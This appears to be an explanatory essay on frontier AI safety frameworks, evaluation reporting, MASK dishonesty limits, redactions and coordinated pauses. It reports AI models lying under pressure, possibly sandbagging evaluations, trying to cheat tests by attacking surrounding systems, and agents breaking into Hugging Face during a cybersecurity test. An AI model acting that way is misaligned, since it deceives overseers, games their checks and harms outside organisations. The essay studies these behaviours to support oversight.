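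All these figures account only for chance in which conversations were sampled. They are reliable only if the conversations are independent and resemble what customers ask, and if the test ran as planned. An interval would not reveal a mistake like the one xAI discovered while testing Grok 4.1, when it found that a settings error had limited the multilingual refusal tests in its earlier model cards to English prompts.

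### When the test stands in for the danger

Testing directly whether a model helps novices build weapons would be dangerous, so evaluators use a *proxy*, a safer task that they hope needs the same skills. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what has to be true for a low score on a proxy to show that a model is safe, and argues that developers should have to state and defend these assumptions.

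For a model that already exists, a low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if at least three conditions hold. The evaluators must have thought of every route by which the model could cause serious harm. The proxy task must be a necessary step toward that harm, so that a model that fails the task would also fail to cause the harm. And the evaluators must have gotten the model to show what it can do. Otherwise the score suffers from *under-elicitation*, meaning it is low more because of the testers' efforts than the model's ability.

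A model's failure to find the mistake in a faulty laboratory procedure is reassuring only if every route to the weapon involves fixing faulty procedures. An attacker who hires a competent technician doesn't need the model for that part. If a model is excellent at spotting mistakes but useless at the rest of the job, the proxy produces a false alarm rather than a missed danger.

Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people. Evaluators can give themselves advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. If they still can't get dangerous help out of it, an outsider with monitored access probably can't either. An outsider who stole the model would have the same advantages, so the argument depends on good security. xAI used part of this approach with Grok Code Fast 1, a model for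 programmers. It removed the safeguards before testing for dangerous abilities and gave the model tools, which it expected to improve the model's performance.

Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to justify the same assumptions for harm that a model might cause by acting on its own. The model might find a route that no human has considered, or succeed in a way no human would, without using the proxy skill. It might also underperform on purpose. Evaluators would need to draw out performance close to the limit of what the model can do, but they can't reliably tell how close they are.

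Frameworks are also meant to stop development before a dangerous model exists, which requires more assumptions. Evaluators look for a *precursor*, a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one. It must always appear first, and early enough for a test to catch it before the dangerous ability arrives. Anthropic's original plan to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute relied on such a gap between the two abilities. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict how large the gap is, or whether there is one, since both abilities might arrive together if they had the same underlying cause. Evaluators must also track everything that improves models, including better data and training methods, and use it to make accurate forecasts, which no one has a track record of doing.

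Companies deal with some of this through a *safety margin*, which means setting the trigger below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous at 60% on some test. Experience suggests that users will find prompts and tools that raise the score by up to 15 points, and that training may add 10 more before the next test. The company then sets its trigger at 35%. Google DeepMind does something similar when it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. A lower trigger causes more false alarms. The margin also helps only with errors whose size someone can estimate, so it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong skill.

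In addition to a margin, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, unless publication would be dangerous, and that outside experts review them. Regulators could stop development if a model looked dangerous, or if its results were reassuring but the developer could not justify the assumptions behind them.

This rule removes the incentive to run a lazy test, but it is very demanding. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions can't be well justified today, so applying the rule strictly would stop much AI development now, whatever the scores. Whether that is a flaw depends on how likely and how terrible one thinks the harm is. Someone who expects catastrophe will want the developer to prove safety, while someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will see the rule as a disguised ban. Both would benefit from seeing the assumptions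 published, and a company could do that without accepting the rest of the rule.

### xAI's limit on lying

In its Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August, xAI (2025) set a numerical threshold of the kind that critics of vague thresholds ask for. Its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment" for the loss of control over its models were "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

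MASK tests honesty under pressure with 1,000 questions. Testers give the model an incentive to lie, ask it separately what it believes, and compare the answers. They count a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies, and dodging a question does not count as lying.

The wording states a condition for deployment, but xAI did not promise to pause anything, and it set out no steps to follow if a model missed the limit. It also wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. Elsewhere it said it "may" temporarily shut down a system that was making a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, but it did not connect this to MASK. It did not explain why it set the limit at one in two. Grok 4, whose model card has the same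 date as the framework, scored 43% on MASK.

Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI wrote that it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because the training taught the model to answer any question without clear criminal intent. The card does not mention the limit of one in two. Gallagher writes that xAI considered the threshold not to apply, which is a fair guess, but xAI never said so.

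xAI's reason has some merit. It ran MASK without the software in which programmers would use the model, so 71.9% may be a poor guide to how often the model would lie to them. But then xAI had no honesty result for the use it cared about. It also acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running the test. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts for its user. And as the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, the limit had no exception for particular uses. xAI could have written "general-purpose assistants only" on 20 August, but it made that distinction on the 26th, when it already had a result over the limit.

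xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) describes the company's next model, which could skip reasoning to answer faster. The model's entry in a Microsoft catalogue, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. The model was therefore under the limit with reasoning and over it without, and the framework did not specify which setting counted.

In November xAI published a table listing dishonesty rates of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, and 46% for the version that doesn't. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* also reported the first figure as a rate of deception, but Gallagher mistakenly calls it "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The error matters because a model that was honest 49% of the time on xAI's scale would have been dishonest 51% of the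 time and over the limit. Grok 4.1 Thinking was just under the limit, though it lied more often than Grok 4.

With 1,000 questions, the Wilson interval around 49% runs from about 46% to 52%. If the questions are a sample of the wider range of situations in which a model might lie, Grok 4.1 Thinking's true rate could be on either side of the 50% limit. A rule requiring the top of the interval to be below the limit would have held it back and let the faster version through. xAI had not specified a rule, so the plain reading is that the model passed because 49% is less than half.

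| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK with new marking |
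| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | MASK with new marking |

The later figures look much better, but the test had changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses a "modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification, and compares the 27% with Grok 4's 43%. It has no MASK result for the mode in which several copies of Grok work together, because the test's instructions interfere with the copies' own. By July the company was trading as SpaceXAI. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) no longer counts answers as lies if the model was obviously playing a role. That may well be a better definition of lying, but SpaceXAI did not report a score under the old marking, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from the model becoming more honest. SpaceXAI also called the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

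The framework's second numerical limit was that models should answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when testers asked them directly, and 20% when they added text designed to trick it. The limit doesn't specify whether it applies to direct questions, questions with such text, or both. The card doesn't say whether these were the questions the limit referred to, and the model might have refused some that the filter missed, so we can't tell from these figures whether xAI kept to the limit.

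xAI resolved each of these uncertainties itself, or left it unresolved. The same thing has happened under a more detailed framework. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity, which according to Gallagher should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. No independent body existed that could settle the question before the release.

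When xAI (2025) revised its framework that December to comply with a new Californian law on AI transparency, it kept the numerical limits and the clause about benefits outweighing risks. xAI (2026) dropped the numbers. The version in effect from 30 June 2026 is stricter in form, because the company promises not to develop, sell or use a model unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But the framework gives no figure for acceptable risk or for the "appropriate safety margins" it mentions, and it leaves the final decision to an overall judgment of the evidence.

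Losing the old limit may not have hurt safety much. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and a model could lie on 499 questions out of 1,000 and still pass. But because the limit was a number, anyone who read the model card for Grok Code Fast 1 could see that xAI had exceeded it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry is below the framework's "safety thresholds", but the framework gives no figures for them, so readers can't check this.

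## Publishing the results whatever they show

Alder promised in March to publish the number of failures by the end of July, whatever it was. Suppose it had promised only to "publish our safety results". If it then found nine failures, it could say in July that the pharmacists were still checking the data, and say the same in October, without breaking its promise. Or it could announce at once that the chatbot had passed eleven of its twelve safety tests, without mentioning that the failed test was about harmful doses.

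Alder could also choose which versions to report. If it withdraws the failed chatbot in July, launches a new one in August and publishes results for "all our current products", it leaves out the nine failures. The new chatbot may be fine, but pharmacies that used the old one for months never learn what it got wrong. Or Alder could test four versions and publish only the result for the one it decides to sell. Like trying several set-ups, that gives a bad product extra chances to pass by luck, and readers don't learn about the other three tests.

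A suspicious pharmacist might treat silence as bad news, since a company with only two failures would have good reason to publish that result. But she can do that only if she knows that Alder ran a test and when the result was due. Without a date, she can't tell a company that is slow to publish a good result from one that is stalling. Alder therefore has to specify in its promise the date, the figures and the versions covered, including any that it tested and never sold.

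### At release, after release and inside the company

Publishing results on the day of release lets customers read them before they rely on the product. It also makes launch day the testers' deadline, when the company most wants them to finish. Anthropic had a mild form of this problem in 2024, when it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ended. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not rush.

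A company could instead promise results within, say, 30 days of release. This gives testers more time, but the public uses the model for a month without seeing the results. That is a poor tradeoff for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it if the results are bad. A late report also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company began testing before release.

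Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short model card some weeks later. That August, 63 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused Google of failing to honour the commitments it had made in Seoul. They objected that the card gave no substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google had labelled the release "experimental", but the signatories argued that a model has been deployed if anyone on the internet can use it.

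Google told *Time* magazine that it was keeping its public commitments. It also said it had shared the model with the Institute, but only after the release on 25 March.

Google has a fair defence against the complaint that it published late, because neither the Seoul text nor the White House commitments of 2023 set a date for publishing results. The complaint about government testers is stronger, because Google had promised to disclose how, "if at all", governments took part. Even an embarrassing answer such as "not before release" would have met that promise. To fill the gaps in the commitments, the signatories asked Google to count public access as deployment, set a timeline for future safety reports, and say for each release who had tested the model and when.

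The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think was about which model version Google's evaluations covered. When Google upgraded this mode in February 2026, it said its existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

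The evidence for this is circumstantial. It rests on the timing and on the size of the jump in Deep Think's score, and developers can also raise a score by letting the same model reason for longer. Google's second answer, that it had run additional safety evaluations, is also inconclusive, since Gallagher mentions no published results from them. To cover versions properly, a promise would have to require that whenever the company changes the weights, the tools or the time a model may spend reasoning, it publishes either new results or an explanation of why the old ones still hold.

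A promise that takes effect at release never covers a model the company keeps for itself. Such a model can still do harm if someone steals it, or if it sabotages the research that staff use it for. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and during that time no launch prompts outsiders to ask questions.

### What a usable report contains

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The standard draws on comments from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and civil society. It has 28 criteria, and a reader can give a report one point, half a point or nothing on each.

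Readers can't interpret a score of 58% on its own, so a report that meets the standard begins by describing the danger the test is about. In one example, the worry is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The developer then says which scores would show that the model has or lacks the worrying ability, and whether it fixed those scores before the test. In another example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence of it and calls for more testing.

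Many of the other criteria cover what someone would need to judge or repeat the test. Some, such as the exact model version, are also in Vaccaro's template for a plan. The developer also reports how many questions it used, how it chose them if they were only part of a longer test, which safeguards were on during the test, and how much the score varied between runs. It compares the model with people or explains why it can't.

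In the last and more unusual group of criteria, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. A company can report disagreement in one sentence, but few would like doing so.

The standard is used to grade only the reporting, so a developer can run a bad test, draw a foolish conclusion and still get full marks if readers have enough information to notice. That information has to be in the report itself. For example, a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the paper that introduced the test.

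McCaslin and colleagues found that existing model reports often leave out basic details of method. Developers often use private tests with little documentation, and some alter public tests without clearly explaining the changes. For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model includes a published test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change probably improves the test, but readers can no longer compare the score with earlier ones unless OpenAI documents what it changed.

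### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a company should publish results from both before and after it adds safeguards to a model. The earlier results show what an attacker could get by stealing the model or getting round its refusals, and the later ones show how well the refusals work.

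They tried the idea on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
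|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying on the knowledge test alone, though GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests. The compliance rates of o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are similar, so they don't show that a stolen copy of o1 would be more useful to a poisoner. Bowen and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say the risk thresholds they applied were arbitrary. Doing well on a multiple-choice test is also very different from being able to make a weapon.

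They found that only OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results of both kinds. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta wrote a single sentence saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1. Alibaba gave only basic results for Qwen-2.5, with safeguards on, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. These models are now old, and the findings describe reporting practice up to early 2025.

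### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models as a group, in addition to the system card for each release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a stated date, which must be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic determines this between reports and has not already published an analysis of comparable risks, it must publish one within 30 days.

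Those 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when its staff start using the model, so the company can delay the deadline by deciding slowly. The policy leaves less room for such delay with the Risk Reports themselves, because a model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always counts.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcomed the coverage of internal models. They also valued Anthropic's promise to explain why it goes ahead with development and release, and said no other leading developer did this in a structured way. But they pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

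Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff about how they used the model, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of such automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes account of corrections METR expected from Anthropic and no longer objects to how Anthropic presented the evidence.

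METR could find the miscounted answer because it had the report and some non-public material, but it could not have found the more serious error in the February report, which Anthropic itself hadn't found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had not worked on its platforms for human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters had also disabled the logging. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it revised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

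In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), says he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after reading this one, in which Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He says his good opinion assumes that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst of it.

The August report also revealed an internal model, "Model 2", somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released by the coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic had no plans to release it, so a promise tied to releases would not have required Anthropic to disclose it. But The Next Web notes that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release, so the public learned of the model without getting the usual results.

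### What a company may black out

Some details should stay secret. Publishing a question about how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, along with a high-scoring answer, comes close to publishing instructions. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer black out the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, as long as readers can still see how hard the question is. If the developer has to withhold something their standard calls for, it shows the material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report.

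Nobody can grow a virus just by knowing that a model got 70% on a virology test, so publishing the score is much less dangerous than publishing instructions. An attacker might still learn which model to try. That could justify withholding the score until the safeguards are ready, but it's a weak reason never to publish it.

Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal reasons and to protect public safety, privacy and intellectual property, and leaves room for other reasons. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. One item in the table of contents of its February report reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Intellectual property is the easiest of these reasons to abuse, because an embarrassing failure in training nearly always involves some detail of how the company trains its models.

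In August Anthropic redacted one incident completely. It had also given its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents and messages and asked it to check a draft for omissions and excessive redactions. The model wrote that the missing incident was among the most informative about alignment and that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version. Readers can't judge whether that is right. A 24-minute review by the company's own product isn't much of an independent check, though Anthropic did publish it, including the criticism.

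Readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company, so someone outside the company has to read the redacted text. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. The current policy requires outside review only if a model could fully replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated research has probably caused a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The redactions must also prevent readers from meaningfully assessing Anthropic's conclusions. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether each condition holds. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but did not for the August report.

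Anthropic has some weaker protections. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. When an outside review takes place, the reviewers see nearly everything and may publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details. The 2025 arrangement with METR seems better than any of these as a routine safeguard, and Anthropic has already shown that it is workable.

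### A legal duty to publish

A company with enough at stake may hide a bad result even if it has promised to publish it. McCaslin and colleagues recount that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it. For many clinical trials, American law now requires the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov whether or not the treatment worked, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The register has set fields for outcomes and side effects, and a sponsor that fails to report risks a fine of more than $10,000 a day.

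In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) used the register's data to find all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 (41%) on time and 964 late, while 1,523 (36%) had no results on the register. Companies were more likely to comply than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

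These figures show that a legal duty with a deadline, a set format and a penalty that is heavy on paper can still leave more than a third of results missing from the place where the law requires them. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. The figures don't show what the law achieved, because nobody knows how many of the sponsors would have reported without it.

DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because sponsors had registered the trials beforehand. No comparable register lists the tests that AI companies run, so when a company publishes nothing about a model, outsiders often can't tell whether a result is missing.

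Regulators had fined nobody when the study appeared. The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after Congress passed the law. It gave the company, Acceleron Pharma, 30 days to submit its results or risk a fine.

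## What a pause stops, who orders it and when it ends

At the end of July, Alder publishes the nine failures and takes the chatbot off sale, as its plan requires. But the plan stops only new sales. Two hundred pharmacies already have the chatbot and are still asking it about doses, even though it has just failed.

Switching the chatbot off overnight could also do harm if the pharmacies have stopped training staff to look up doses by hand. A better clause might require Alder to warn every customer the same day, block the kinds of question the chatbot got wrong, and give pharmacies two weeks to return to manual lookup before shutting the chatbot down.

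An AI developer can stop training a model, stop its own staff from using it, hold back its release, or withdraw it from people who already have it. The right choice depends on where the danger is. If criminals might misuse a model, holding back its release removes most of the risk, though the model could still be stolen. If the model might break out of the company's own test environment, holding back its release would not prevent that, because the escape can happen before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

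A pause can also stop safety work that should continue, because researchers often need to run a model to make it safer. When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems that August, it moved safety and alignment work first.

Alder's plan names the university as the judge of the score but doesn't specify who orders the sales staff to stop. If that person's bonus depends on sales, they may be slow to give the order. One sensible arrangement is to let any one of several people order a pause but require all of them to agree to end it. A mistaken pause would lose Alder a few days of sales. The loss is greater for a training run, though developers save copies of a model during training and can usually continue from the last one.

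The first sign of trouble is often ambiguous, so a clause also has to specify what happens while staff investigate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a strict rule for individual activities. Automated monitors watch training runs and tests in which a model uses tools, and they alert the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If work instead continued until someone confirmed the danger, staff who wanted to carry on would have a reason to investigate slowly.

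The condition for restarting is the hardest part to write. Suppose Alder's other chatbot, which handles orders, has a true failure rate of 2.5% against a limit of 2%. With 1,000 conversations and the rule based on the measured rate, it has about an 18% chance of passing by luck. If Alder may retest it every month until it passes, it has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.82^6) of being back on sale within six months, even if Alder has improved nothing. The clause could require Alder to identify the cause of the failures and show what it changed. It could also apply the stricter rule to retests, requiring the top of the interval to be within the limit, in which case this chatbot would pass about one test in a thousand.

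A fixed end date avoids the retesting problem but creates another, since six weeks will pass whether or not anyone has fixed the product.

Somebody also has to confirm that the pause happened. Anyone can check whether Alder has stopped selling its chatbot by trying to buy it. But confirming that an AI company has stopped a training run requires access to the company's computing records.

### Pausing together

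A developer that pauses alone leaves its rivals free to build a model with the same dangerous ability a month later. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way round this at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute known as GovAI. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain work.
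3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The pause in the second step covers more than the model that failed. The developer stops training and fine-tuning that model, cancels or delays scheduled training runs, and holds back similar models. It restricts access to similar models that customers already use, which is possible only if it never released their weights. It also stops publishing related research, so others can't quickly reproduce the ability. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether it should also stop the research itself.

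Some important terms remain undefined, including which score counts as dangerous and when two models are "similar". Suppose one company's model learns to plan serious cyberattacks while a rival is training a model half the size on different data. The rival would have a strong incentive to argue that its model isn't similar. A company that has fallen behind, meanwhile, might exaggerate the danger in its own results if doing so would make the leaders pause. An auditor that tests every participant's models could reduce both problems.

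In the survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That is strong support for pausing in principle, but it leaves open how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

The scheme may also conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. A pact between developers to withhold their best models could look like such an agreement, even if the motive was safety. The risk varies between the four versions that Alaga and Schuett discuss. In the first, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, so no agreement is needed. In the second, which carries the most legal risk, developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions.

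In the third version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. Alaga and Schuett think involving a third party could avoid some of the antitrust concerns. It might, since each company would deal with the auditor and not with its rivals, but a court could still treat matching contracts as one agreement. In the fourth version, the law requires the tests and the pause, so the companies don't need an agreement with each other.

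In the late summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that they had paused some training. Each company had just discovered that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and each gave its own incidents as a reason, whereas under the GovAI scheme Anthropic would have paused because of what OpenAI found. Some people still saw the pauses as a first case of coordination, and Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which both companies had endorsed.

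### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues' study, which found phrases like "may consider" in most companies' promises, is the most detailed assessment of these frameworks. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

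Stelling and colleagues treat a pause as the last of several steps. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses a measurable warning sign and the level of protection it must have in place when that sign appears. If it can't reach that level, it pauses. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so most of them lack a clear first step.

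The wording about pauses also weakens the promise to pause. If Alder had promised that it "may consider suspending sales as appropriate", it would keep that promise whatever it did. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. If a company's head of safety wants to stop a training run and its chief executive overrules her, outsiders can't tell whether he broke a rule or used a power that the framework gave him. Only Anthropic documented a position resembling an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

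The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company with a vague clause may still pause promptly. Stelling and colleagues also concede that low scores may be natural in a young field. That explanation is weaker for governance, because companies can decide who may stop a training run without any advance in the science of testing. A company that combined the best existing governance practices would score 75%, but the median company scored 20%.

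OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At "Critical", it requires such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

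| Company | Framework | What stops, and until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Release at High, and unprotected development at Critical, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | OpenAI's leaders, with board oversight |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 2026 | No unconditional pause, since Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026 | Anthropic |
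| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Release or development, under conditions that depend on whether the company finds the risk acceptable | Google DeepMind |
| xAI | Risk framework in effect from 30 June 2026 | Development, sale and use, until xAI determines that the risks are acceptable | xAI |

xAI's clause has the broadest scope, but it may never take effect, because xAI itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's clause at least separates release from development and ties each to a named level. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to meet European law. It kept the older framework for its own decisions about severe risks, but announced in August that it would revise that framework.

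### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI immediately paused every run in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. This was an emergency response, and OpenAI didn't attribute the pause to any threshold.

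The next pause did follow from a threshold. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The framework itself requires safeguards once a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra had. That was a cautious reading of the rule, and a good one, because confirming the suspicion took more than three weeks.

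A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The second of these has led to a dispute about whether OpenAI had already reached the Critical threshold in July. According to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the agents got into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. OpenAI had given them a different task, so they devised the attack as well as carrying it out. If that counts as Critical, the framework required stronger safeguards before the attack, and the August pause came too late.

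OpenAI says that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and that Astra took no part in the attack. The wording gives OpenAI some support, since an attack on one company doesn't meet the first condition, which requires "many" systems. The second condition is harder to dismiss, and depends on whether Hugging Face's servers were "hardened" and the agents' strategy was "novel". Neither word has an obvious cut-off, and the company that would have to pause decides what they mean. A clause could avoid this argument by treating any model that causes a serious incident as having reached the higher level until tests show otherwise.

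OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

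In the same post, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model and declared it safe enough to release, with access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities restricted. This is consistent with the pause, which lasts only until the safeguards are ready. The main question is therefore how OpenAI decided that they were ready.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built a test based on the July attack, with difficult tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Both are large improvements, but OpenAI did not give a figure that Astra had to reach, so someone who thinks 91.5% is too low has no rule to appeal to. Refusals are, however, only one of several layers of protection.

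OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this training, a model practises tasks, often using tools, and is rewarded for doing them well, so it can misbehave in much the same ways as it can in a test. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, looked for weaknesses by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. It disclosed the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended.

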